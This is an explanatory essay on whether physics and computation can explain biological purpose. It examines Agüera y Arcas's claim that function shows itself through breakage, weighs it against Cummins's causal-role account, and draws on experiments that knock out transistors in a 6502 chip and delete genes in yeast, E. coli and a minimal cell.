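# Can thermodynamics and computation explain the origin of purpose? Breakage as a test of function

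## What is purpose, and why is it hard to find in physics?

A kidney filters waste out of the blood, and biologists explain its shape and internal structure by that job. By contrast, once a geologist has worked out how a rock formed and which minerals it contains, there is no further question of what the rock is for. Yet kidneys and rocks consist of the same kinds of atoms, which obey the same laws, and none of those laws includes a term for purpose. This raises the question of where the kidney's job comes from, which philosophers have disagreed about since Plato and Aristotle.

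Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google and founder of its Paradigms of Intelligence research group, draws on thermodynamics (the physics of heat, work and disorder) and the theory of computation to explain how purpose arises. He argues that purposes arise without a designer wherever computation is possible, because things that copy themselves outlast things that do not, and that we can recognise a function by the fact that it can break. He made this argument in a short book, *What Is Life?* (2024), which became the opening part of *What Is Intelligence?* (2025). That part is also online as *Origins*, from Antikythera, the research programme behind the book series.

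The function of a part or trait is what it is for; a heart's function, for example, is to pump blood. A purpose is the end that a thing or its activity serves, whether or not anyone intended it. Teleology is explaining something by the end it serves. The philosopher Christian Wolff coined the word in 1728, according to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990). In *Teleology*, the philosopher Matthew Tugby gives the example of a knife, which is sharp because its function is to cut. He also gives the example of a donkey curling back its top lip, which exposes an organ that senses pheromones in the air, though the donkey seems to be laughing. Someone who learns what the movement does has learned part of why donkeys have such lips.

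A thing can be useful for something that is not its function. Noses hold up spectacles, but no one thinks that noses are for that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) gives this as an example of an accidental benefit that a theory of function should exclude. Most philosophers also want such a theory to allow for malfunction, in which a thing fails to do what it is supposed to do. Neither a rock nor a stopped heart pumps blood, but only the heart has failed at something. A physicist could describe every atom in both objects without finding that difference.

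### Functions and goals

Having a function is different from behaving in a goal-directed way, and a household thermostat illustrates both. The mathematician Norbert Wiener described how it works in *Cybernetics*. Someone sets the desired temperature. When the house is colder than that, the apparatus opens a damper or sends more oil to the furnace, and when the house is warmer, it reduces the fuel. The difference between the setting T* and the room temperature T, written T* − T, controls the furnace, and the furnace's heat reduces that difference. No person takes part once the dial is set. The system as a whole has a goal in the sense that it brings the room back toward the set temperature after a disturbance.

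The thermostat contains a strip of two metals that expand by different amounts, so the strip bends as the temperature changes. Its function, as Tugby puts it, is to gauge temperature. But the strip has no goal, and it would bend the same way on a scrapheap.

The best-known account of goals of this kind is *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow. Andrew Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that it grew out of war work. Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it.

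Rosenblueth and colleagues defined purpose in steps. Behaviour is any change of an object relative to its surroundings. It is active if the object itself supplies the energy, so the flight of a thrown stone is not active. Active behaviour is purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed at a goal, meaning a final state in which the object stands in some definite relation, in space or in time, to another object or event. They admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague. Negative feedback makes the account more definite, because the object's remaining distance from the goal then controls and corrects what the object does next. They allowed that some purposeful acts are too quick for this. A frog striking at a fly, for example, gets no feedback from the fly once the strike has begun. They reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled by feedback.

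By this standard, a clock does not behave purposefully. Somebody designed it with a purpose, and it has a function, but its hands don't move toward a final state. A torpedo that seeks its target does behave purposefully. Unlike the clock, an amoeba that follows a source of stimulation pursues a goal in the 1943 sense, though it would be odd to ask what the whole amoeba is for.

Feedback can also fail in a recognisable way. A machine steering toward a moving light may overshoot, swing back, and overshoot by more, until it misses the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, until the water spills.

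This removed an old objection to teleology, that explaining an activity by a future end seems to make the future act on the past. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought teleology had been discredited chiefly for this reason. But a furnace lights because the room is cold now, so the warmth that follows doesn't have to cause anything in the past. Tugby makes a related point about functions. A knife that never cuts anything still has the function of cutting, so no future cut can be what gives it that function.

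Feedback does not explain where the goal came from. A householder chose the thermostat's setting, but nobody chose the temperature a mammal's body maintains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, biologists who took up the feedback account used feedback to explain how a body steers toward a state, and natural selection to explain why bodies with such feedback exist.

### Final causes and natural selection

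Aristotle counted ends among the causes of things. He called the end for which a thing exists or happens its final cause. Plato had thought that the ends of living creatures came from outside them, from a divine craftsman who modelled the world on eternal patterns. Aristotle placed these ends within the creatures themselves. In his view, a growing embryo contains both the source of its own development and the end toward which it develops. The physician Galen applied this idea to anatomy, explaining each organ by its contribution to the activity of the whole body, and his approach dominated medicine until the seventeenth century.

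Descartes and his contemporaries are usually said to have then thrown final causes out of science and kept only matter in motion, though historians now doubt that the break was so clean. Robert Boyle, for example, thought that mechanical and teleological explanations of living things were compatible. Physics, at least, stopped using final causes. To predict where a cannonball will land, one needs its position, its velocity and the forces on it, but nothing about where it ought to end up. Quanta Magazine's *How Life (and Death) Spring From Disorder* illustrates what this leaves unexplained by comparing a cannonball dropped from the Tower of Pisa with a pigeon dropped from the same place. The pigeon breaks no physical law, but nobody would try to forecast its path from those laws.

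So purpose disappeared from physics but remained in biology, where it needed another justification. Immanuel Kant argued in 1790 that people cannot help seeing organisms as if they had purposes, because our faculties are limited. William Paley, an English clergyman, argued in 1802 that organisms have purposes because a benevolent Creator designed them, and the human eye was one of his main examples.

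Darwin's 1859 theory explained the eye without a Creator. Organisms vary, offspring inherit some of the variations, and some variants leave more offspring than others. Animals that saw slightly better left more descendants, generation after generation, and the resulting eye looks designed. In *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology*, the biologist Francisco Ayala (1970) called the principle "differential reproduction" and stressed that it is a mechanistic process that nonetheless produces structures directed at ends. Darwin's contemporaries disagreed about whether he had removed teleology from biology or revived it, and philosophers still disagree.

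Selection, though, can act only on things that already reproduce and pass on their differences, so it cannot account for the first of them. Darwin knew this, and in 1863 he wrote to his friend Joseph Hooker that it was "mere rubbish, thinking, at present, of origin of life". Eight years later William Thomson, the future Lord Kelvin, told the British Association that dead matter cannot come alive except under the influence of living matter, and that he was as sure of this as of gravitation. Agüera y Arcas raised the same problem in a 2026 interview with MIT's Poggio Lab. He called the standard picture of random mutation and selection "deeply unsatisfying" on the question of origins, because it leaves unclear how the process could have started.

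### The second law and living order

Thermodynamics seems at first to make such a start even less likely. Matter left to itself moves toward equilibrium. Iron rusts, hot things cool, and a dead bacterium in a beaker of water breaks down into simple molecules that spread evenly through the water.

The reason is statistical, and the Antikythera text explains it with a billiard table. Suppose the balls roll without friction and lose no energy when they collide. A viewer could not tell whether a film of them was running forwards or backwards, because the laws of motion work equally well in both directions. Now suppose the film shows fifteen of the balls rolling together into a motionless triangle while the cue ball shoots away. Any viewer would recognize an opening break played backwards. The laws of motion allow this sequence, but there are vastly more ways for the balls to be scattered than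 to form a triangle, so they practically never drift into one.

Entropy is the measure of this. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger (1944), in *What is Life?*, gave Ludwig Boltzmann's formula for it as

entropy = k log D,

where k is a fixed number, Boltzmann's constant, and D measures disorder at the scale of atoms. One can think of D as the number of microscopic arrangements that would look the same to an observer who cannot see the atoms. Take N molecules of gas in the left half of a box and remove the partition. Each molecule now has twice as much room, so the number of arrangements grows by a factor of 2^N and the entropy grows by N k log 2. The chance of finding all the molecules back on the left at some later moment is one in 2^N. For a hundred molecules that is about one in 10^30, and a thimbleful of air holds more than 10^19 molecules. The second law of thermodynamics is the general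 form of this result: the entropy of an isolated system tends to rise until it reaches a maximum, called equilibrium, after which nothing further happens that anyone could observe.

A system that has not yet reached equilibrium can do work. While the gas is all on the left, it will push a movable wall to the right, and the wall can turn a crankshaft. Once the gas has spread evenly, the molecules hit the wall equally hard from both sides and it stays still. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 needed cold water as well as hot steam for the same reason. A system's free energy is the part of its energy that is available to do work. At a constant temperature T and volume, physicists write it as F = E − TS, where E is energy and S is entropy, and the most work the system can do is the amount by which F falls. If the energy stays the same and the entropy rises, the free energy falls.

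Schrödinger asked why a living thing keeps moving and exchanging material for much longer than one would expect, when an inanimate object in uniform surroundings usually soon comes to a standstill. His answer was that an organism feeds on "negative entropy". It takes in highly ordered compounds and returns them in a degraded state, which gets rid of the entropy it inevitably produces. Plants get their negative entropy from sunlight. Schrödinger thought the usual explanations of what food provides were absurd. He argued that it could not be the material as such, since one atom of nitrogen is as good as another, or energy, since an adult's energy content stays roughly constant.

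Schrödinger's fellow physicists objected to the phrase, and he replied in a later note that he would have written about free energy instead if his audience had been physicists. His colleague F. Simon also pointed out that people cannot live on charcoal or diamond pulp, although either, together with the oxygen to burn it, counts as a well-ordered system. Schrödinger conceded that the energy content of food does matter, partly because a body disposes of its surplus entropy by giving off heat.

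None of this breaks the second law. If an organism's entropy falls, the entropy of its surroundings rises by at least as much, so the total does not go down. The same is true of a refrigerator. But consistency with the second law shows only that physics permits kidneys, not why they exist. Low entropy alone cannot explain purpose either, since a salt crystal is highly ordered and is not for anything.

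Schrödinger suspected that living matter involves "other laws of physics" that were still unknown. Agüera y Arcas quotes the remark in connection with the seemingly spontaneous rise of complex living things, but Schrödinger based it on a narrower case, the gene. The laws of physics he knew were statistical and owed their regularity to enormous numbers of atoms, whereas the hereditary material was tiny yet kept its order very durably. He called this "order based on order" and thought it set life apart from the systems physicists were used to.

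Scientists disagree about whether purpose has a physical explanation. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr held that purpose and historical accident make biology unique among the sciences. Physicists, biologists and computer scientists debated his view at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico in 2016 but reached no consensus, according to Quanta Magazine. Those who disagreed with Mayr tended to start from the idea that living things process information.

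### The argument in five claims

Agüera y Arcas starts there too, and his argument relies on one idea from computer science. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device with a head that moves along an endless tape, reading and writing symbols according to a fixed table of rules. This Turing machine can carry out any calculation that a person could do by hand, given enough time and tape. Turing also proved that there are universal machines, which can do the work of any other Turing machine if its rules are written on the tape as a program. The definition doesn't specify what the head and tape are made of, so a computer need not be electronic.

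With that in place, the argument comes down to five claims.

1. Function marks off life. Agüera y Arcas told Julien Crockett (2025), in *Is There Anything “Artificial” About Artificial Intelligence?*, that "function is exactly what defines life". On this view the material is secondary. Insects and birds have wings of quite different stuff, and both kinds serve for flight. Cells can make ATP, the molecule that carries their energy, with oxygen or without it. He would count as alive any self-modifying, computational state of matter that can grow, heal and replicate itself heritably, whatever its chemistry.

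2. Function shows itself by breaking. Half a rock is still a rock, while half a kidney is no longer a working kidney. This is the breakage test: a thing has a function if altering its parts can break it and not merely change it. Agüera y Arcas extends the test to computers, which in his view must be purposive, since otherwise nobody could call them broken or buggy.

3. The second law favours what copies itself. Any statue wears away in the end, but a pattern that keeps making copies of itself can outlast every single copy. Agüera y Arcas calls this dynamic stability, a term he shortens from the chemist Addy Pross. Matter tends to pass from less stable forms to more stable ones. Once stability includes this kind, he writes, "Darwinian selection is equivalent to the Second Law", because a better replicator (a replicator being anything that causes copies of itself to be made) is simply a more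 stable thing.

4. Copying is computation. A crystal can grow by acting as a template for more crystal, but a machine with internal parts cannot serve as its own template. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out around 1950 what it would need: a coded set of instructions, a mechanism that follows them to build a new machine, and a mechanism that copies the instructions for the new machine to carry. Following coded instructions step by step is what a Turing machine does. Agüera y Arcas therefore takes it as literally true, and no metaphor, that DNA is a program.

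5. Purpose therefore arises wherever computation is possible. Given surroundings that can support computation, some randomness and enough time, replicators will appear, and having appeared they will persist. Their parts will have functions, because a change to those parts can put an end to the copying. "Life is what happens in a universe where computation is possible", as Agüera y Arcas told the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London. His main evidence is an experiment in which random strings of code, in a tiny programming language called bff, began after millions of chance encounters to copy themselves and one another. In his reading, whatever acquires the purpose of propagating itself lasts longer than whatever has no purpose, so that there is, as he put it to Crockett, "a Darwinian selection for purpose right from the beginning".

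## Is a function whatever breaks when its parts are altered?

The breakage test matters to Agüera y Arcas's argument because the programs in his experiment have no designer to ask what they are for. If breakage reveals function, an observer can find a thing's functions by damaging it and seeing what stops working.

He has given the test in two forms. In the contrast he drew for Crockett, halving a rock gives two rocks but halving a kidney ruins it. The book's example is a program that has begun to copy itself. According to the Antikythera text, an unlucky mutation can "break" the program, leaving it unable to reproduce. He judges the rock and the kidney by the pieces left after a cut through the middle, and the program by what the whole can still do after a change to one small part.

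Breakage could be used to test for function in three different ways. On the division test, a thing has a function if its halves are not the same kind of thing as the whole. On the capacity test, it has a function if altering a part takes away something the whole could do. On the failure test, it has a function if altering a part makes the whole fail at something it is supposed to do. The failure test is closest to the ordinary meaning of "broken", but it presupposes a standard for what the thing should do. The other two tests seem to need no such standard, so they look more promising for anyone who wants to find purpose using only physical facts.

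### Cutting things in half

Biologists have used division to decide what counts as an individual, a word that literally means "indivisible." Alverdes observed in *Individuality* that a person can survive losing an arm or a leg, though the severed limb dies. Cutting a higher animal into two roughly equal parts kills both halves at once.

Planarians, which are small flatworms, do not behave this way. If someone cuts one in two, each piece grows into a complete worm. The new tissue comes from stem cells called neoblasts, which can make up almost a third of the animal's cells and can produce every other type. On the division test, a planarian is like a rock, because cutting it produces two worms rather than a broken one. Yet a planarian has a branched gut that digests its food and tiny hairs that move it, and these clearly have functions.

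The division test also errs in the other direction, by attributing a function to things that have none. Half a round pebble is not a round pebble, and a water molecule that has been split is no longer water, yet neither the pebble nor the molecule is for anything. The result depends heavily on which noun one starts with. "Rock" covers lumps of almost any size and shape, so half a rock is almost certain to be a rock, while "round pebble" covers a much narrower range.

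Even the kidney is a less clear example than it seems. Surgeons often treat a kidney tumour by removing only the affected part, and the rest keeps filtering blood. A kidney has roughly a million filtering units working in parallel, so it can lose a limited number of them much as a rock can lose a chip.

The contrast is still partly right, because a rock is much the same all the way through, while a kidney has unlike parts in a particular arrangement. Agüera y Arcas makes a related point in the Antikythera text when he writes that living matter has to be "lumpy", since a uniform material cannot carry out general computation. But altering one part at a time reveals more about how a thing's parts work together than cutting it in half does.

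### Losing a capacity

The capacity test can be stated precisely. Let S be a system, X one of its parts, and C something that S can do. Intervene on X, by removing it or putting it into a different state, while holding the rest of S fixed. Then see whether S can still do C. In symbols, let C(x, r) be 1 if S can do C when X is in state x and the rest of the system is in state r, and 0 if it can't. If x₀ and r₀ are the actual states, X passes the test when

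C(x₀, r₀) = 1, but C(x′, r₀) = 0 for some altered state x′.

This clearly distinguishes breaking a thing from merely changing it. An alteration that leaves C at 1 is only a change. For example, let C be copying in a self-copying program. The computer skips any character that isn't an instruction, so replacing one such character with another changes the program but doesn't stop it copying. Damaging the loop of instructions that does the copying breaks the program, because it reduces C to 0.

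The capacity test works better for the planarian than the division test did. A planarian's mouth is on its underside, near the middle of the body, so a piece cut from the front has no mouth and cannot feed until its remaining cells build a new one. Checking just after the cut will correctly show that the worm needs its mouth to feed, but checking weeks later won't show this, because the rest of the system will have changed by then.

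Kidneys are a harder case for the test, because most people have two and can live well with one. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, used this against the philosopher Ernest Nagel, whose account of function was very close to the capacity test. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation*, Nagel took "the function of the heart is to pump blood" to mean that vertebrates, organised as they are, have circulation only if they have a heart. Cummins replied that the function of his left kidney was to remove waste from his blood, although his right kidney could normally do this alone. He added that if scientists had at first known only about left kidneys, everything they said about that organ's function would have been false on Nagel's account.

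Let C(left, right) be 1 if the blood stays clean enough to live and 0 if it doesn't, where each kidney is marked 1 if it works and 0 if it is missing. C is 0 only when both kidneys are missing, so removing either one alone makes no difference, and the test misses what each kidney does. One remedy is to test the left kidney with the right one already out of action, so that C falls from C(1, 0) = 1 to C(0, 0) = 0. Cummins accepted that such special conditions exist in principle. But he pointed out that the brain also has duplicated mechanisms, and that scientists can know what some of these do without being able to say under what conditions each would become indispensable. Those conditions might even differ from one person to the next.

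A simpler remedy is to measure how much of the capacity is left. Two healthy kidneys filter about 180 litres of fluid a day. Removing the left one, with everything else held fixed, cuts this to about 90, so the left kidney contributes to filtering. In a real patient, the remaining kidney soon grows and makes up part of the loss. The all-or-nothing test misses the left kidney's contribution because people have far more filtering capacity than they need to stay alive.

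A stone arch poses a worse problem for the capacity test because it passes easily. The keystone at the top keeps the two sides from falling inward, so the arch collapses if it is removed. If a mason built the arch, it is natural to say that the keystone is for holding it up. But boulders sliding into a ravine can jam in the same shape, with the topmost boulder holding up the others in the same way. Nobody put that boulder there, and few people would say that it is for anything.

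| Case | Division test: are the halves no longer things of the same kind? | Capacity test: does altering a part cost the whole a capacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | No, there are two rocks | Yes, if the capacity is holding down a tent |
| Kidney | Yes, if the cut stops it working | Yes, for filtering blood |
| Planarian | No, there are soon two worms | Yes, for feeding, until a new mouth grows |
| Person who loses one of two kidneys | Yes, since half a person is not a person | No for staying alive, yes for litres filtered |
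| Boulders jammed in an arch | Yes, since half an arch is a heap | Yes, for spanning the ravine |

Whether a rock can break depends on whether anyone has a capacity in mind for it. The rock was supposed to be the clear case of a thing that cannot break, but a camper who uses one to hold down a tent may find that half of it is too light.

### Who chooses the capacity?

Cummins built this dependence into his own account. He thought Nagel and others were wrong to treat a part's function as an explanation of why the part is there. In his view, functions explain how the whole does something. His example is an assembly line. Each worker or machine does a fairly simple task, and the tasks, done in the right order, yield the finished product. A worker can do many things, but the worker's function on the line is whichever of them helps explain how the line makes the product. If the line makes two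 products, a worker's task may matter to only one of them.

The general definition, slightly simplified, is that X has the function of doing F in system S, relative to an analysis of S's capacity C, if X can do F in S and the analysis correctly explains C partly by citing this ability. Philosophers call these causal-role functions. The heart's causal-role function is pumping, relative to an explanation of how the circulatory system carries food, oxygen and waste around the body.

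This is close to the capacity test but improves on it in two ways. It requires only that X contribute to C, not that X be indispensable, so the second kidney is not a problem. It also requires an account of what X does. Breaking X shows only that something has gone missing, so biologists who disable a gene or study a damaged brain must still work out what the affected part normally does.

On Cummins's account, a function also always belongs to a part of something larger, so a whole organism can have a function only if it belongs to a larger system, such as a hive or an ecosystem. Agüera y Arcas's test, by contrast, is meant to show that a whole thing has a function because altering its parts can break it. Damaging a kidney's tubes may show that the tubes help it filter, but one has to look at the body to show that the filtering is for anything.

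Both accounts leave someone to choose C, and almost anything can be chosen. Cummins himself objected to earlier theories that any effect of a part contributes to some activity or condition of the whole. The heart makes the circulatory system noisy, and the appendix makes people vulnerable to appendicitis. If either organ is removed, the body loses the corresponding "capacity". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another example, from the philosopher Paul Griffiths, in which a bit of dirt gets stuck in a pipe and happens to act as a one-way valve. Once cleaned, the pipe can no longer control the flow, but it would be odd to say that the dirt had a function.

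Cummins answered that the appropriateness of talking about functions is a matter of degree. It is most appropriate when the parts' abilities are much simpler than the whole's ability and different in kind, so that the organisation of the parts explains most of what the whole can do. The heart's throbbing helps explain the throbbing sound of the circulatory system, but both are throbs, so the explanation depends little on organisation. According to the encyclopedia, critics have found this standard vague.

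Vague or not, Cummins's standard separates the rock from the kidney better than halving does. The force with which the camper's rock presses down is just the sum of what its bits contribute. A kidney cleans blood with filters and tubes, none of which could do the job alone. The arch falls somewhere between them. A single boulder can withstand squeezing but cannot span a ravine, whereas a simple arrangement of boulders can span one. So Cummins's standard gives the jammed boulder a modest claim to a function because of how the boulders are organised. His account does not try to answer the further question of whether the boulder is there *for* holding up the others.

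Some philosophers think biology needs more than this. McClamrock, in *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, agreed with Cummins about what functional explanations explain, but suggested adding a condition about the part's history. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, argued that even explanations of how bodies and brains operate rely on notions of function other than Cummins's.

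### Fixing the capacity as survival

An obvious way to take the choice away from the investigator is to let C always be the system's own persistence or replication. Agüera y Arcas does this in effect, since the mutation that "breaks" his program is one that stops it reproducing. He treats the kidney similarly. The liver turns ammonia into urea, the heart pumps the blood, and the kidney's work makes sense only alongside theirs. In the Antikythera text, he writes that each of these functions is purposive because they supply one another's inputs and so together form "a network of dynamically stable cycles".

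This is an improvement. A program that stops copying itself tends to disappear from the soup of programs, even if an investigator finds its length or symmetry more interesting.

Among philosophers, Nagel also tied functions to goals such as survival and reproduction. Tugby defends a more general version, in which something performs a function when it contributes to a goal of a system. Survival would be one such goal, but the theory then needs a separate account of what makes something a goal.

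Cummins considered a version for biology, in which a part's functions are the effects that help the organism contribute to the survival of its species. He granted that this fits a good deal of what biologists say. For instance, single-celled animals that live in fresh water have a contractile vacuole, a small chamber that expels excess water before it can burst them. Some marine species have the same structure but tend to lose water rather than take in too much. The proposal correctly implies that expelling excess water is the vacuole's function only in fresh water.

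But he also thought the proposal leaves out functions that biologists would want to keep. If pigeons had plenty of food, no serious predators and no need to migrate, flying would only waste energy. If C is survival, their wings would then no longer have the function of enabling flight. Cummins thought we would still say they had that function, and that anatomists would still want to explain how the bones work together in flight. A defender could reply that such wings are leftovers, and that the anatomists are describing what the wings can do rather than what they are for. That reply seems tenable, but accepting it means giving up some of the ways biologists ordinarily use the word "function".

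The proposal also counts accidental benefits as functions. Adrenalin speeds up metabolism, which helps overweight people lose harmful fat. This helps them survive, but Cummins denied that it is a function of adrenalin. Ruling it out requires a fact that breakage cannot reveal, such as why the body makes adrenalin.

The test also depends on whose survival counts. In some species of salmon, reproducing kills the fish, so its sex organs work against C if C is the survival of the individual but are essential to C if C is replication. The soup of programs raises the same difficulty. Agüera y Arcas reports that short pieces of code sometimes copy themselves inside a longer program that is also copying itself, and that they can damage the longer program's copying code. A mutation that disables such a piece breaks the piece but protects the longer program. He accepts that one cannot say what is stable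 without "some model of a self or selves", and he finds such selves at every scale from molecules to the whole Earth. So even if C is fixed as survival, the investigator still has to choose S.

Human tools make the choice of S matter even more. Agüera y Arcas wants computers to count as purposive, but a phone does not repair or reproduce itself, so cracking its screen cannot impair its replication. He therefore treats people and their technology as one larger system that does reproduce. That is reasonable enough for phones, but he widens the system further, saying that clouds and rivers serve "critical ecological functions" in the water cycle and that the planet's rocks and sand belong to the same network of dependence. On this view a rock might have a function after all, and the difference between a rock and a kidney becomes one of degree.

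The jammed boulders still pass the test. Removing the top boulder destroys the arch, so that boulder contributes to the arch's persistence as directly as any organ contributes to an animal's. To exclude it, "persistence" has to mean dynamic stability, which depends on continual copying or rebuilding, whereas an arch merely resists falling down. Agüera y Arcas seems to intend this meaning, which excludes the boulders but not flames and storms, since they also last by being continually renewed.

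Cummins had a more basic objection. Even if biologists do single out the effects that help a species survive, there must be a reason to call those effects functions. If the reason is that organisms themselves have the function of keeping their species going, then that function needs explaining too. If there is no further reason, the proposal describes how biologists use the word "function" without saying what it means. Agüera y Arcas's network of cycles avoids an endless chain, because each organ's function depends on the others and none has to come first. It is less clear that the network explains why these effects count as functions. Selection for persistence would explain why the world contains so many parts that help their wholes to persist, but it is a further step to say that this is what the parts are for.

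### Definition or evidence

How much these objections matter depends on whether breakage is meant to define function or only to indicate it. Agüera y Arcas doesn't settle this. When he argues that computers must be purposive because we can call them broken, he treats breakage as evidence. Elsewhere he seems to offer a definition. In *What is Intelligence?*, Agüera y Arcas (2025) writes that "A function is what it does", and that two functions are equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. The Long Now Foundation (2025) described his view as a twist on a maxim of the cyberneticist Stafford Beer, "The purpose of a system is what it does."

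That definition fits badly with the breakage test. Suppose someone drops a pocket calculator, and afterwards it shows 5 for 2 + 2. It still turns inputs into outputs, so it still computes a function in the mathematical sense, though not addition. If its function is simply what it does, nothing is wrong with it. To call it broken, we have to compare what it does now with something else, such as what it did before or what its makers intended. Philosophers disagree about whether an account based on capacities can supply that comparison, and *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* argues that it can.

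Defining function by breakage is circular, because "broken" already means something like "no longer able to perform its function". Cummins made the same complaint about the philosopher Carl Hempel, who had explained functions by their contribution to a system's "proper working order". Cummins said that being in working order just means being able to perform one's functions. Replacing "broken" with "has lost capacity C" avoids the circularity, but then the jammed boulders also count as having functions.

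Breakage works better as evidence of function than as a definition of it. If small changes to many parts of a thing all destroy the same complicated ability, the parts probably work together to produce it. But the evidence can mislead in both directions, as the second kidney and the boulders show, and an observer can gather it only after deciding which ability to watch. Agüera y Arcas describes an artificial kidney from the near future, a small object full of carbon nanotubes. He says that nothing intrinsic to its atoms specifies this function, and that what matters is what the object can do in the right context. Someone who found it on a beach and snapped it in two could not tell that they had broken anything unless they had thought to run blood through it first.

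## What do experiments that break parts reveal?

Biologists and neuroscientists have relied on something like the capacity test since the nineteenth century, first by studying damaged brains and later by deleting genes. The psychologist Richard Gregory thought many of them misread the results. Taking a resistor out of a radio may make the radio howl, but as Gregory pointed out in *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, this doesn't mean the resistor was a howl suppressor. He thought neurologists made this mistake when a patient developed a symptom after losing brain tissue and they concluded that the tissue had been preventing the symptom.

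A radio can howl when some of an amplifier's output leaks back to its input and goes round again. If each trip multiplies the leaked signal by g, n trips multiply it by gⁿ, so the leak dies away when g is 0.8 but grows into a howl when g is 1.2. A resistor meant to set the voltage in one stage of the circuit may also happen to keep g below 1. It then passes the capacity test for keeping the radio quiet, although the designer didn't put it there for that.

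Gregory argued that removing a part leaves a "modified total system", in which each remaining part works differently because its surroundings have changed. This is a problem for the capacity test, which requires an investigator to alter one part while holding the rest fixed. Even if the other parts are left in place, their behavior changes.

### Breaking a processor one transistor at a time

Gregory's warning is hard to check on a brain, because nobody knows the right answers in advance. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) instead used the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely and that ran early home computers and games consoles. Another team had photographed the chip and traced its wiring in enough detail to simulate all 3,510 of its transistors, which are tiny electronic switches. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders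 and Pitfall on the simulation. They damaged one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay "on", and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors | Share of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,565 | 45% |
| One | 186 | 5% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

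The 186 transistors that stopped a single game carry out simple operations, such as adding, that any program can use. Jonas and Kording therefore called it "grossly misleading" to conclude that such transistors are specific to one game, as a neuroscientist might do by calling a similar brain cell a Donkey Kong cell.

A general-purpose part can seem to belong to one game. If a fault stops an adding circuit from carrying a one into the next column, the circuit still gets the binary sum 10 + 01 = 11 right, because that sum needs no carry. But it gives 00 for 01 + 01, which should be 10. A game that never needs this carry while starting up will start normally, while another game may crash, even though the part's function in both is to carry.

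The 1,565 harmless transistors may still have a function. Breaking a transistor that matters only later in a game would not stop the first frame from appearing. And if a transistor is normally on during start-up, forcing it on changes very little, whereas forcing it off might have stopped all three games.

Breaking larger pieces can give clearer results. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, imagined a neuropsychologist with a hundred computers that someone had hit with a hammer. She picks out the few with only display problems and finds that their damage overlaps at the video card. She correctly concludes that the display needs the video card, though she still doesn't know how the card makes a picture. Jonas and Kording also accepted that destroying a whole graphics chip might separate broad functions. Gregory similarly thought that damage might show roughly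 where vision and memory are located in the brain. Breakage seems to work best when the pieces removed match the machine's real divisions, but investigators often don't know those divisions beforehand.

### Genes that cells can lose

Geneticists have run a similar experiment on living cells. Researchers deleted the roughly 6,000 genes of baker's yeast one at a time and found that the yeast needs a little under a fifth of them to survive in a rich broth. In 2006, a team tried to delete each of about 4,300 genes in the bacterium *E. coli* and failed with about 300. If the capacity is survival and the test is all-or-nothing, more than four-fifths of yeast genes and nine-tenths of *E. coli* genes seem to have no function.

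This is misleading partly because cells, like people with two kidneys, have backups. *Bacterial genome reductions* describes an early attempt to shrink the *E. coli* genome, in which researchers found pairs of genes where the cell could survive losing either gene, but not both. Geneticists call these synthetic lethal pairs. A later strain, missing 29.7% of the genome, survived but took almost twice as long to divide and had an abnormal shape.

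Measuring growth gives a more sensitive test than counting survivors. Suppose a mutant lacking gene a grows at a fraction fₐ of the normal rate, and one lacking gene b grows at f_b. If the genes work independently, a cell that lacks both should grow at about fₐ × f_b. With fₐ = 0.9 and f_b = 0.8, that is 0.72. If the double mutant grows at 0.3 instead, each gene was probably making up for some of the loss of the other. Michael Costanzo and colleagues, who made more than 23 million double mutants of yeast, reported in 2016 that about 550,000 pairs did worse than expected.

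This method soon becomes impractical for larger groups of genes. With 6,000 genes, there are about 18 million pairs and 36 billion groups of three. If three genes can each do the same job, testing every single and double deletion would still not reveal it.

The other reason is that laboratory conditions are easy. A rich broth supplies amino acids, for example, so a cell growing in it doesn't need the genes for making them. In 2008, Maureen Hillenmeyer and colleagues exposed yeast deletion strains to hundreds of chemicals and other stresses. They found that 97% of the genes affected growth in at least one condition, including most of those that had seemed useless in broth.

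### Genes that cells cannot lose

Even when deleting a gene kills a cell, biologists may not know what the gene was for. The J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States ran into this problem when it tried to build a bacterium with as few genes as possible. The researchers first chose genes based on what biologists already knew about them, but according to *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering*, that design did not produce a living cell. They then inserted pieces of DNA at random into a genome of 901 genes to see which genes the cell could survive without.

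The result, in 2016, was JCVI-syn3.0, which has 438 genes for proteins and 35 for working RNA molecules. It divides about once every three hours, compared with once an hour for the natural bacterium. When the cell was announced, biologists could not give a specific function for 149 of its genes, and for 79 of these they could not name even a broad functional category (Breuer, Earnest and colleagues, 2019, *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell*).

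A decade later, biologists still don't know the function of about 15% of the protein-coding genes. In *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0*, Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) proposed molecular roles for some of these by comparing the proteins' sequences and predicted shapes with those of better-known proteins, rather than by breaking more genes.

They also found genes that can look essential for the wrong reason. Some bacteria carry a gene for a toxin next to a gene for an antitoxin that restrains it. Deleting the antitoxin gene leaves the toxin unrestrained, which can kill the cell. Unlike Gregory's resistor, the antitoxin really is a suppressor, but the cell needs it only because the toxin is there and might do just as well without either.

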